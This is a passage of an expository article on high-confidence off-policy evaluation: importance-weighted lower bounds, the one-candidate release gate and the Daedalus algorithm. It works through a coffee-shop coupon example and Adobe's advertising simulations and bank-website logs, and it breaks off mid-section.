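# High-confidence off-policy evaluation in practice: advertising, recommendation, tutoring and medical dosing

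## How a lower bound decides whether a new policy is released

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a statistical method for judging a new decision rule from records of decisions that an older rule made. It produces a lower bound, a number that the new rule's average performance exceeds with a stated confidence, usually 95%. An organisation can compute this bound before using the new rule on anyone, and use it to decide whether to release the rule. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) named the method in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* and introduced a bound tight enough to be useful on realistic amounts of data. Researchers could already estimate a new rule's performance from old records, but mostly without any indication of the error, which can be very large.

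A coffee shop's app might send each member one coupon every Monday, for either a drink or a pastry. The rule that picks the coupon is a policy. It gives the probability of each action (the two coupons) in each situation (what the app knows about the member that morning). If the app has so far picked coupons by tossing a fair coin, the coin toss is the behaviour policy, which is the policy the app used while collecting its data. A trajectory is one member's record over ten weeks, including the situation, the coupon and whether the member came in each week. The return is the total reward in a trajectory, here the share of the ten weeks in which the member came in, so it lies between 0 and 1.

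The owner is now considering an evaluation policy under which the app sends the coupon that matches the member's last order with probability 0.9, and the other coupon with probability 0.1. The owner wants to know this policy's average return, but has only records from the coin toss.

### Reweighting the records

By luck of the coin, some members received mostly matching coupons. Their ten weeks look much like ten weeks under the new policy, so they should count for more. Members who received mostly the wrong coupon should count for less. The importance weight sets the exact amount. Write q(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s under the evaluation policy, and p(a|s) for its probability under the behaviour policy. A ten-step trajectory then has the weight

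w = q(a₁|s₁)/p(a₁|s₁) × … × q(a₁₀|s₁₀)/p(a₁₀|s₁₀).

Each matching coupon multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The importance-weighted return is the weight times the return R, and its average over all members estimates the new policy's performance.

Why this average is right in expectation takes two steps. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the world, such as how members react to a coupon and what they order next. The world's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The weight therefore equals Q(τ)/P(τ), the probability of the whole trajectory τ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, even though nobody knows either probability. Averaging over the trajectories that the old policy produces then gives

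Σ P(τ) · [Q(τ)/P(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ Q(τ) · R(τ),

and the right-hand side is the expected return of the new policy. The owner needs no model of how customers behave. This is the main attraction of the approach over its chief rival, which fits such a model and runs the new policy inside it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fitted model gives steadier estimates, but that its bias is generally hard to quantify from the data.

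The problem comes from a few very large weights. One member in 1,024 receives ten matching coupons in a row and gets the weight 1.8¹⁰, about 357. A member with a single mismatch gets about 40. Nearly 95% of members have three or more mismatches, and their weights are all below 0.5. If every return is close to 1, about 35% of the expected total comes from the one member in 1,024 with no mismatches. A sample of 100 members has a 91% chance of containing no such member, and its average is then usually well below the true value. The rare sample that does contain one gives an estimate that is far too high, so the estimate can be unbiased and still be too low most of the time.

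Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shows the same pattern in a simulated gridworld, where an agent moves about a small grid for up to 100 steps. Over 500,000 trajectories, the average weighted return was 0.900, correct to three decimal places. Yet about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, and the largest was 68, though the true mean cannot exceed 1. The largest possible value was about 10⁶⁰.

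Long trajectories make this much worse. Jiang and Li note that the variance of such estimates easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the coffee shop, where each step is a week, the mean squared weight is 1.64 for one week, about 141 (1.64¹⁰) for ten weeks, and nearly 20,000 for twenty.

A convenient summary of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give as much precision as the weighted data. The usual formula is

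(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which for large samples comes to roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. The records of 100,000 members are thus worth about 710. The figure can flatter a small data set, though. If no member with the weight of 357 happens to be in the sample, nothing in the formula registers the absence, and the effective sample size looks healthier than it is.

### Four ways to compute the bound

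Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns, X̄ their average, and 1 − δ the confidence level, so δ = 0.05 for a 95% bound. All four methods assume the trajectories are independent, and the first three subtract a margin from an average.

The Hoeffding bound is the simplest:

lower bound = X̄ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Here b is the largest value that a weighted return could take. The bound requires only that the weighted returns are independent and lie between 0 and b. It is exact, meaning that it holds whatever the shape of their distribution. But the margin is proportional to b, so a large b widens it even if no trajectory's weighted return comes near b.

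Thomas and his co-authors replaced b with a threshold c that the analyst chooses. Any weighted return above c is lowered to c, giving Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Lowering values can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the Y's is also a lower bound on the mean of the X's. To the Y's they applied an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the sample variance s² as well as the average:

lower bound = Ȳ − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2s² · ln(2/δ) / n ).

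The range now affects the bound only through the threshold c, in a term that shrinks like 1/n, whereas the Hoeffding margin shrinks like 1/√n. Raising c makes that term larger, but setting c too low discards too much of the true mean. The proof requires c to be chosen independently of the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it using one twentieth of the trajectories and computed the bound from the rest. This bound is also exact, and it assumes that the weighted returns are not negative but needs no upper limit on them.

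Their test shows how much the truncation matters. It used the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The average weighted return over 100,000 trajectories was 0.191. The largest observed weighted return was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The 95% Hoeffding bound was about minus 5.8 million, and the empirical Bernstein bound without truncation was about minus 130,000. Neither is informative, because returns in this problem cannot be below zero. With truncation, the bound was 0.154.

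The Student t bound is the one found in any statistics textbook:

lower bound = X̄ − t · s/√n,

where s is now the standard deviation of the X's and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.645 for large samples at 95%. It assumes that the average is normally distributed. With enough data that is nearly true of any average with a finite variance, but how much is enough depends on the tail.

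The bootstrap bound uses simulation to avoid that assumption. The analyst draws n values from the data at random, with replacement, records their mean, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 means estimates the unknown spread of the average, and the bound is roughly their 5th percentile. The version used here, BCa, also corrects for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population. Like the t bound, it is approximate, so its error rate should be near 5% but may be higher.

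Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, used artificial data to test how often a 95% lower bound exceeds the true mean, which should happen at most 5% of the time. In each of 100,000 trials, they drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a long upper tail, and computed the bound. The exact truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound did so less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap bound stayed around 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as five, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

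The exact bound had an error rate of zero where 5% was permitted, so it was lower than it needed to be. It is less clear whether the approximate bounds are as safe as they look in this test. Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because it resembles importance-weighted returns, but its skewness is about 1.4, while that of the coffee shop's weights is about 27. Skew tends to make a lower bound more cautious, because a sample that misses the large values has too low an average, but Thomas and colleagues say this is not guaranteed.

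### What the bounds cost at the coffee shop

Suppose the shop has records for 100,000 members and every return is close to 1. The weighted returns then have a standard deviation of about 11.8 and a maximum of 357. At 95% confidence, the margins are as follows.

| Bound | Margin with 100,000 members | Members needed for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1.4 | 1.9 billion |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | 0.14 | 11.5 million |
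| Student t | 0.06 | 3.8 million |

The Hoeffding margin is wider than the whole range of possible returns, so the bound is useless. The truncated bound is ten times tighter because it uses the variance. Truncation itself doesn't help here, since the best threshold is the maximum weight. On the mountain car, where the maximum weight was vastly larger than any observed, truncation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Even the t bound needs data from millions of members to confirm a difference of one percentage point.

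Jiang and Li observe that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that people use normal approximations instead. The table suggests why, though in this example a strict interval needs three times as much data as the approximation, which some owners might accept.

Changing the policy reduces the number of members needed far more than changing the formula does. Suppose the owner chooses a halfway policy that sends the matching coupon with probability 0.7. The step ratios become 1.4 and 0.6, the mean squared weight over ten weeks falls from 141 to 4.4, and a t margin of 0.01 requires about 92,000 members instead of 3.8 million. The owner would presumably also give up part of the improvement.

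Better estimators can also shorten the tail. Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 but introduces bias. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which is an estimate of the old policy's performance. With little data, the estimate is therefore biased towards the old policy's performance, and Thomas found that the resulting lower bounds can be too high when the new policy is worse than the old one. He argues that this does little harm if the threshold for release is the old policy's performance, since bias towards the threshold rarely causes a bad policy to pass. That seems right for a threshold at or above the old performance, but it fails if the owner sets the threshold lower, say because a small loss would be acceptable.

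Jiang and Li's own remedy, the doubly robust estimator, starts from a model's prediction of the return and applies the weights only to the difference between the prediction and the recorded outcomes. When the predictions are good, the large weights multiply small numbers. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier, but it remains unbiased as long as the model is fitted to separate data. The method can't remove the noise caused by randomness in the outcomes, such as when a member stays at home because of rain.

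### The gate

The gate is the rule that a policy goes live only if its lower bound clears a set bar. The bar is usually the baseline, the performance of the policy now in use. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* the procedure runs like this:

1. Fix the bar and the confidence level before looking at any results.
2. Split the trajectories at random, with one fifth for training and four fifths for testing.
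3. Search the training part, as widely as you like, for a single candidate policy.
4. Compute the candidate's lower bound on the test part, once.
5. Release the candidate if the bound is at or above the bar. Otherwise report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The third step needs care because the policy with the best estimated return often fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore used the training data to predict what each policy's lower bound would be on a data set the size of the test part. They then took the policy with the highest estimated return among those they predicted would pass. With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that look good by chance, so they also tried restricting it to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. On the simulated mountain car, the exact bound could certify an improvement with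 900 trajectories, or with 400 when they searched only mixtures.

In the coffee shop example, the choice of which policy to test can decide whether the owner gets a new policy at all. Suppose the coin toss has an average return of 0.90 and the owner's policy has an estimated return of 0.95. With 80,000 members in the test part, the t margin is nearly 0.07, so the lower bound is about 0.88. That is below the coin toss's 0.90, so the result is "No Solution Found", although the new policy is probably better. Now suppose the halfway policy gets half the improvement, for an estimated return of 0.925. Its margin is only about 0.01, so its lower bound is above 0.91 and it is released. The certified gain, which is the lower bound minus the baseline, is a little over 0.01, compared with an estimated gain of 0.025.

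The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the owner could collect the records afresh many times, with the same baseline and new policy, and compute the bound each time, it would lie below the new policy's true performance at least 95% of the time. The one bound the owner actually has is either right or wrong, so the 95% is not the probability that this particular bound is right.

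The gate releases a policy worse than the bar with probability at most 5%, but as Thomas points out, this does not mean that 95% of released policies are better than the bar. If all of a team's candidates are worse than the old policy, the gate might still release five of them in a hundred runs with fresh data. That is within the guarantee, yet all five releases would be mistakes. How far one can trust a release therefore depends partly on how good the candidates tend to be, which the bound does not measure.

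### Why only one candidate takes the test

A busy team is most likely to break the rule about testing a single candidate. Suppose the owner tests two policies on the same data and releases whichever passes. If both are worse than the bar, each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of releasing a bad policy can be as high as 10%. With twenty bad candidates, it could reach 100%, or 64% if the tests were independent. Tests on the same records are not independent, so the real figure is likely to be lower, but finding out by how much would take further analysis.

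Searching the full data for the policy with the highest lower bound, and then reporting that bound, is the same error on a larger scale, because the search compares thousands of policies. Thomas tried this in preliminary experiments and found error rates well above the permitted level. More generally, Jiang and Li state that the policy must not depend on the samples used to evaluate it, or the estimate is no longer unbiased. A team that fails the test, adjusts its policy and tries again on the same test data breaks this rule, just as it would by trying both policies at the outset.

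The simplest correction for testing several candidates is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05 and twenty candidates, each is tested with a 99.75% bound instead of a 95% bound, which requires about 2.9 times as much data under the normal approximation. Testing only one candidate avoids this increase, but the fifth of the data used to choose it is then unavailable for the test.

Thomas and colleagues relaxed the rule for a version of the gate that runs repeatedly as new data arrive. They recommended keeping old test data for later rounds, even though those data had already influenced which policy was running and so, indirectly, the next candidate. They judged this influence to be small compared with the exact bound's excess conservatism. This seems to have held in their simulations, where the share of policies wrongly declared safe was below 0.6% on the mountain car problem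 and zero on two others. An approximate bound is less conservative, so the argument for reusing test data is weaker.

### What has to be true of the data

Even an exact bound is exact only under assumptions about how the records were produced. If one of these assumptions is false, more data does not help, because the bound then approaches the wrong value.

The first assumption is that the old policy's action probabilities were recorded. The importance weight divides by these probabilities, so errors in them compound across steps. Software that chooses actions with a random number generator can easily log the probabilities. Where people made the decisions, an analyst has to estimate them.

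The old policy must also have tried what the new one would do, a condition known as overlap. If the app never sent pastry coupons to tea drinkers, the records contain nothing about how tea drinkers respond to them. With plain importance weighting and returns that can't be negative, the missing trajectories count as zero, so the bound is too low but still valid. In practice, a more common problem is that the old policy tried an action only rarely. An action it took one time in a thousand can produce a weight of a thousand in a single step. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of guarantees of this kind, warns that poor coverage can make them vacuous even when the problem is otherwise simple, and advises delaying deployment until more data are collected.

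The environment must also be stable, so that members respond to coupons after the release as they did during the recording. Changing habits can violate this assumption. Thomas points out that stability usually holds only roughly, so the guarantee is approximate whichever bound one uses, and assuming a normally distributed average as well may be a minor addition.

Finally, there must be no hidden causes of the logged actions. Suppose the baristas could override the app, and tended to give drink coupons to people they knew would be in all week. The records would then link drink coupons to frequent visits that the coupons did not cause. The true probability of each action would depend on something missing from the log, so the cancellation behind the importance weight would fail and the bound could be too high. Randomisation by computer rules out hidden causes, but with records of human decisions,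 analysts have to assume there are none because the records cannot confirm it.

### Simulators, held-out logs and live tests

Evidence that a gate works comes in three kinds, and they differ in which of these assumptions they put to the test.

In a simulator, the researcher can run the new policy a million times and learn its true performance almost exactly. The researcher can then count how often a bound is wrong and find out how much data it needs, which was two million simulated visitors in the first advertising study by Thomas and colleagues. But a simulator normally satisfies the bound's assumptions by construction, because its customers do not change their habits and the researcher knows every action probability. A simulation therefore tests the mathematics and the code, but not whether the assumptions hold in practice.

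Held-out logs are records of real people that the researcher sets aside while choosing the policy. They contain real noise and rare rewards, so the widths of bounds computed from them are good evidence of how much data an application needs. But the new policy has still never run, and any estimate of its performance comes from reweighting the same kind of records. A hidden cause or a change in behaviour would therefore distort the check as well as the bound.

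A live test runs the new policy on real users, students or patients, ideally with random assignment between the new policy and the old one. It is the only way to compare the certified gain with the gain obtained. It also needs fewer records, because data from the new policy itself need no weights. At the coffee shop, records from 15,000 members under the new policy would bring even the Hoeffding margin down to 0.01, while the same precision from the coin toss would take records from 1.9 billion members. However, the test would expose those 15,000 members to a policy not yet shown to be safe.

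## Choosing advertisements at Adobe: tests in a simulator built from website data

Thomas and his co-authors were working at Adobe when they published the truncated bound, and they had in mind its use with Adobe Target, a product that companies use to choose an advertisement for each visitor to their websites. When someone requests a page, the software turns the information it has about the visitor into a list of numbers and uses them to pick an advertisement. A bad policy loses clicks for as long as it runs, so a company has reason to want some assurance about a new policy before switching to it.

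Systems that choose advertisements usually treat each visit as a separate problem and show the advertisement that the visitor is most likely to click now. Thomas and colleagues treated all of a user's visits as one trajectory, because the advertisement someone sees today may affect what they click next week. This allows better policies but makes them harder to evaluate, since every extra visit adds a factor to the importance weight.

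### What two million simulated users could show

For their first study, Thomas and colleagues used an in-house Adobe tool to fit a simulator to data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The simulator represents each user with 31 numbers. At each of 20 visits, the policy picks one of two broad classes of advertisement, the simulated user either clicks or doesn't, and the simulator updates the 31 numbers. The return is the user's total number of clicks.

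The old policy gets a click on about 0.38% of visits, or 0.0765 clicks per user, so at least 92% of users never click. Choosing between the two classes at random does about as well. The new policy, from one of Adobe's reinforcement learning algorithms, gets 0.086 clicks per user, an improvement of 12%. Thomas and colleagues measured both figures by running each policy on a million simulated users. When they write that they "deployed" the new policy, they mean in the simulator, not on Adobe's website.

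They computed the 95% lower bound at three points. The last column shows the certified gain as a share of the true gain, which is 0.0095.

| Simulated users | Lower bound | Certified gain | Share of true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million under the old policy | 0.077 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 5 million under the old policy | 0.0803 | 0.0038 | 40% |
| The same 5 million, plus 1 million under the new policy | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 47% |

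The paper gives the last bound as 0.81, which is evidently a misprint for 0.081, because 0.81 would be more than nine times the new policy's true performance.

The 5% is sensitive to rounding. A bound reported as 0.077 could have been anything from 0.0765 to 0.0775, which puts the share between zero and 11%. It is safer to say that the gate begins to let new policies through at roughly 2 million users. Thomas and colleagues remark that such a small guaranteed improvement might not justify the overhead of changing policies, and give this as their reason for collecting another 3 million trajectories.

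The data should be tested only once. Computing a bound, finding it too low and computing it again on a larger set that includes the same records mildly breaks this rule. With three looks, the chance of at least one wrong bound could be as high as 15%, unless the intervals are designed to stay valid however often they are checked. The repeated looks probably did no harm here, because the exact bound is so cautious.

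The margin between the bound and the true value fell from 0.009 to 0.0057 as the data grew from 2 million to 5 million users, which is consistent with a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If this pattern holds, certifying 70% of the gain would take about 20 million users, and certifying 90% about 180 million.

Collecting 2 million trajectories would take roughly two to four months of the website's traffic, if the several hundred thousand daily visitors that Thomas and colleagues report are each counted once per day. Each trajectory contains 20 visits, so 2 million of them contain 40 million visits. It would take about a week only if each trajectory were a single visit. Thomas also notes in his dissertation that nobody can tell when a user's trajectory has ended, because people may come back after any length of time. He sets this difficulty aside for simplicity.

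### What a small live test would have cost

The simulator's figures also let us compare the gate with simply trying the new policy on some users. If the company had tried it on 50,000 users, their returns would need no weights, and even the exact bound would have a margin of about 0.007 if clicks are close to independent. The bound would be around 0.079, better than the one from 2 million old records. With a t bound, the margin would be about 0.002.

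If the new policy had been 12% worse instead of 12% better, the company would have lost about 475 clicks in this test. A large website seems to have little reason to spend months avoiding that loss. The case for using old records is stronger where a bad policy could do more harm than losing some clicks, or where the records already exist and the company wants to screen a policy before testing it.

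The third row of the table also looks odd. By the same arithmetic, the million users under the new policy would by themselves give an exact bound of about 0.085, enough to certify nearly nine tenths of the gain. Yet adding them to the 5 million old records only raised the bound from 0.0803 to 0.081.

This seems to have happened because the analysis gave every trajectory equal weight in the average. Judging by the size of the margins, the weighted returns had about 250 times the variance of ordinary returns, so one record from the new policy was as informative as roughly 250 from the old one. Mixing a million good records into 5 million very noisy ones mostly wastes the good ones. The theorem behind the bound allows a separate threshold for each trajectory and gives more weight to trajectories with low thresholds, which would have suited the new data, but Thomas and colleagues used a single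 threshold throughout to keep the procedure simple.

### The older bounds on the same data

The Hoeffding bound never rose above minus 22 clicks per user, even with 20 million trajectories. For the margin to be that wide with so much data, the largest possible weighted return must have been at least 80,000 clicks, although a user can click at most 20 times. Even a moderate difference between the policies can produce such a number. If the new policy is about one and a half times as likely as the old one to choose the advertisement shown at each of the 20 visits, the weight is in the thousands.

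Thomas and colleagues also tried the empirical Bernstein bound without truncation and a bound that T. W. Anderson published in 1969. Anderson's bound uses the whole distribution of the sample and depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible one, which is a big advantage with importance weights. On the simulated mountain car it gave 0.055, a little over a third of what the truncated bound gave. The truncated bound was also clearly the tightest of the four on the advertising data. Anderson's bound also requires all the records to come from a single old policy, so it could not have handled the final pool of 6 million.

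### A later simulator that needed less data

In his dissertation, Thomas repeated the tests with a simulator fitted to data from a different company, in the Fortune 20. By then, Adobe had reduced the description of a user from 31 numbers to 10. Thomas also shortened the trajectories from 20 visits to 10, because few people returned to the website more often than that.

He reports results as clicks per visit. The old policy got 0.00432 and the new one 0.00496, an improvement of nearly 15%. With 100,000 trajectories, which he describes as a realistic amount for this client, the exact 95% lower bound was 0.00447, which certified a little under a quarter of the true gain. The first study needed 20 times as much data to certify a gain close to zero.

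Shorter trajectories are part of the reason. Thomas had also improved the estimator so that it weights each click by only the ratios for the visits up to and including that click. A policy's choice at the eighth visit can't affect a click at the third, so leaving out the later ratios removes noise without introducing bias. The same rough calculation as before suggests that fewer than ten old records were worth one new one here, compared with about 250 in the first study. The figure is approximate because it rests on a single data set.

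One tenth of these records came from a policy that picked advertisements at random. Thomas says companies commonly serve a small share of users this way to make later analysis easier. This is useful for a gate because it guarantees that the records contain some examples of every action.

Neither simulator models how a policy affects how often users return, which a company would care about, because every user makes a fixed number of visits. Thomas notes that this makes clicks per visit and clicks per user equivalent here, but that clicks per user is the better measure when policies do change how often people return.

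### Searching for a policy that will pass

Both of these tests fixed the new policy in advance and measured only how much data the bound would need. The second study, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, instead examined which policies could be certified with the available data. Its basic procedure is the one-candidate gate from the previous section.

Thomas and colleagues give every possible policy a score. If they predict that a policy will clear the bar, its score is its estimated performance. Otherwise, its score is its predicted lower bound. This lets the search make progress towards the bar even when no policy yet seems likely to clear it. A general-purpose optimiser runs the search by repeatedly varying the numbers that define a policy and favouring the variations that score well.

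Thomas later reported that candidates often failed the test even though the training data had predicted a pass. Searching only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one reduces this problem by limiting how far any probability can move. If the old policy shows an advertisement with probability 0.4 and the mixture is half and half, the new probability must be between 0.2 and 0.7. To choose the proportions, Thomas and colleagues split the training records into as many as 20 parts, searched with one part left out, scored the result on that part, and repeated this for each part.

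They present mixing as a protection against candidates that look good only by chance, but it also reduces the amount of data needed, as the halfway policy did at the coffee shop. For example, an old policy might pick between two classes of advertisement at random, while a new one always makes a definite choice. The arithmetic below covers 20 visits and assumes that the gain is proportional to the new policy's share of the mixture.

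| Share of new policy in the mixture | Largest possible weight | Old records worth one new record | Data needed to certify a gain, relative to the 20% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 38 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 3,325 | 87 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 19,000 |

A mixture that gives the new policy a weight of one fifth achieves a fifth of the gain, but is thousands of times easier to certify than the new policy alone. Lowering the weight further doesn't make certification easier, because the gain shrinks faster than the noise.

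The drawback is that the gate can only approve small changes to the policy. When Jiang and Li tested a similar gate on the mountain car problem, it could not accept policies very different from the old one using ordinary importance weighting. Their doubly robust estimator allowed much larger improvements, and with 5,000 trajectories it was at least as safe.

Other researchers have since used the procedure as a benchmark. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) compares a new method with a version that tries mixtures with the old policy in steps of 10% and returns the one with the highest lower bound. The comparison includes δ settings of 0.9 and 1, which correspond to confidence levels of 10% and zero, so at those settings the procedure gives little or no guarantee about the result.

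### Daedalus: repeating the cycle

After a company releases an improved policy, it will want to look for an even better one, and it can now use records from the new policy to do so. Thomas and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this called Daedalus, after the father in Greek myth who told Icarus to be careful.

Daedalus keeps a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the old policy. In each round, it runs the policy on the list with the highest estimated performance and collects a batch of new trajectories. One fifth of the batch goes into the training set and the rest into the test set. It then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and has a higher estimated performance than every policy on the list, it joins the list and will usually be the next policy to run.

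The safety threshold stays at the original policy's performance throughout. Thomas and colleagues chose this for cautious customers who want to know that automatic tuning won't leave them worse off than when they started. A later policy could therefore be worse than the one it replaces and still count as safe. A user who wanted protection against that could raise the threshold after each release, but this would require more data.

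The original version of Daedalus throws away its test set after every release. This keeps the tests clean, but the algorithm has to build up each new test set from nothing. Daedalus2, the version that Thomas and colleagues tested, keeps all the old test data, which have some indirect influence on later candidates, as the previous section explained.

The influence is limited, since each test returns only a pass or a fail. Even so, the proof by Thomas and colleagues covers Daedalus2 only when it uses the exact bound, and only until the policy first changes. Until then, the original policy produces all the records, regardless of the test results.

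### Why thousands of users were enough

The advertising test of Daedalus2 again took place in a simulator. It collected trajectories in batches of 50 at first, then 100 and 500, up to a total of 3,000. All versions of the algorithm found improvements within those 3,000 trajectories. The bootstrap bound needed the least data and the exact bound the most, with the t bound in between. Thomas and colleagues write that the bootstrap could guarantee improvement with as few as 50 trajectories, but they say this about advertising, a gridworld and the mountain car together, so the figure may not apply to advertising.

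These tests needed far fewer trajectories than the 2 million in the first study, and the papers only partly explain why. The less demanding bounds can't be the main reason, because a t bound would still have needed roughly a third as many trajectories as the exact bound on the first study's data, and the exact bound also succeeded within 3,000 trajectories here.

The second study's search for policies that the data could already certify explains much more. The first study took whatever policy Adobe's algorithm had proposed and waited for enough data to certify it. The mixing table shows that the search alone can reduce the amount of data needed by several orders of magnitude. Repeating the search also helps. Thomas found that Daedalus2 usually ended up with better policies than a single search using the same number of trajectories, because data from a good policy are more useful for finding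 an even better one.

None of this would have been enough if the possible improvement had been as small as in the first study. With 3,000 trajectories, the test set contains 2,400. At the first study's click rate, the exact bound would have a margin of about 0.02 clicks per user even with unweighted records. That is about twice the first study's entire gain of 0.0095, so no choice of candidate could overcome it. The policies that Daedalus2 found must have been better than the old one by far more than 12%.

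The published results suggest the same. The plot of average performance runs from 0.06 to 0.2, so the best policies may have done about three times as well as the original, but the units are unclear. The axis is labeled "normalized", and if that means what it does elsewhere in the paper, users clicked on at least 6% of visits, about 16 times as often as in the first study. If the axis shows clicks per user, 50 trajectories would contain only three or four clicks under the old policy, and it is hard to believe anyone could certify an improvement from so few.

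The accounts also disagree about which data the simulator was built from. The 2015 paper says that the data came from a Fortune 20 company and that this is the only difference from the first study's simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), a later overview that Thomas co-wrote, describes the same test with the first study's details: a Fortune 50 company, 31 features, 20 visits and clicks on 0.38% of them. It also repeats the claim about 50 trajectories, now in a discussion of advertising alone. The earlier account is probably more reliable, because it was written just after the experiment.

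In the dissertation's simulator with 10 visits per user, a random policy got clicks on 0.27% of visits, a figure that looks more typical. Thomas reports that the gate with the bootstrap could improve on the initial policy with as few as 1,000 trajectories, and that both the bootstrap and the exact bound could do so reliably with data from a few thousand users. His plots of single-round results start at 10,000. For the repeated version he used batches of 25,000, which he equates to a week of data from a small company. Most websites that advertise could still easily meet a requirement of somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 users.

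### How much the absence of errors proves

Daedalus2 never wrongly declared an advertising policy safe, but each version of the algorithm had only 10 trials. If each trial involved a single decision, a version with a true error rate of 5% would have a 60% chance of making no errors in 10 trials, and one with a true error rate of 25% would have about a 6% chance.

Pooling the results would provide more evidence. Four of the six versions used approximate bounds, which makes 40 trials. If the error rate were 5%, there would be a 13% chance of no errors in 40 trials. Each trial also contained several decisions, but these share most of their data, so they don't count as separate evidence.

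Another reason for caution is that the gate can wrongly approve a candidate only when the candidate is worse than the bar. If the original policy left a lot of room for improvement, as it apparently did, the search may seldom have proposed a bad candidate, and even an unreliable gate would have made few errors. A harder test would run the gate on policies known to be slightly worse than the old one and count how many passed.

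The formal guarantee is also weaker over a whole run than in a single round. In any one round, the chance of adding a bad policy to the list is at most δ. These chances can add up, so the chance of adding at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most kδ, or 1 if that is smaller. The 2015 paper has 2δ instead of kδ, which would be correct only for two rounds. Thomas's dissertation from later that year and the account by Theocharous and colleagues both have kδ.

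With batches of 50 to 500 trajectories, a run of 3,000 takes between 6 and 60 rounds. At δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one bad policy could be as high as 50% over ten rounds, and from 20 rounds onwards the limit reaches 100%, so nothing is guaranteed. These limits apply to the original Daedalus. Daedalus2 has no proven guarantee over a whole run, though its results in simulation suggest that its real error rate is far below these limits.

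### From the simulator to the product

Adobe clearly intended to use the gate on real websites. It applied for patents on the method, and the first claim in *Risk Quantification for Policy Deployment* describes computers that release a new advertising policy if a statistical guarantee shows, with enough confidence, that its performance reaches a threshold based on the current policy's. *Searching for Safe Policies to Deploy* (2016), a companion application filed in November 2014, also mentions news recommendation, patient diagnosis and automatic drug administration as possible uses.

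Thomas writes that by September 2015, Adobe's researchers were regularly using a plot based on the bound to evaluate new policies. The plot shows the confidence that a policy will reach each possible level of performance, so a manager can see the risk of a loss as well as the chance of a gain. The curve is valid at any single point chosen beforehand, but not at all points at once. According to Thomas, the researchers were still working to transfer the technology to the team behind Adobe's product, so his account is evidence of use only inside a research group. The two 2015 papers and the dissertation don't compare a certified gain with the gain on a live website.

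A live website would also have tested the assumption that users' behaviour is stable. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017) say in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* that this assumption is typically false, particularly in digital marketing. According to the second 2015 study, companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. The truncated bound can handle daily retraining because it can combine records from many old policies. But a bound that needs months of records reflects visitors' average behaviour over those months, which may differ from the behaviour of the visitors the new policy will serve.

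## Bank and hotel websites: bounds computed from real visitor logs

In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Adobe's researchers Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh also computed lower bounds directly from real visitor logs. The logs came from the websites of two banks, which showed each visitor one of a small number of offers and recorded whether they clicked. The researchers never ran the new policies, so the evidence comes from held-out logs.

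The first bank's campaign had 7 offers and received about 200,000 visits in a month. The second bank's campaign had 12 offers and about 4 million visits.

### Why only the randomly served visitors could be used

When people first came to either website, the software assigned them to one of two groups for the rest of the campaign. One group saw offers picked at random, and the other saw offers picked by a targeting strategy. The random group made about 20,000 visits (10% of the total) at the first bank and 250,000 (6%) at the second.

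The researchers trained their policies on the targeted visits and tested them on the random ones. For the random group, the probability of each offer was exactly 1/7 or 1/12, so every importance weight was known and none was extreme. A targeting strategy may almost never show some offers to some people, which makes the weights huge or undefined. Training on the targeted visits was less of a problem because it only involved predicting clicks, which needs no weights. Assigning people rather than single visits to groups also helped, because one known policy then produced each visitor's whole trajectory.

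The researchers trained two kinds of policy. The greedy policy uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to pick the offer that the visitor is most likely to click now. The long-term policy comes from fitted Q iteration, an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it gives every recorded visit a target value, which is 1 for a click or 0 for no click, plus 0.9 times the highest value it currently predicts for the same person's next visit. A random forest then learns to predict these targets, and the next round uses its predictions to compute new targets.

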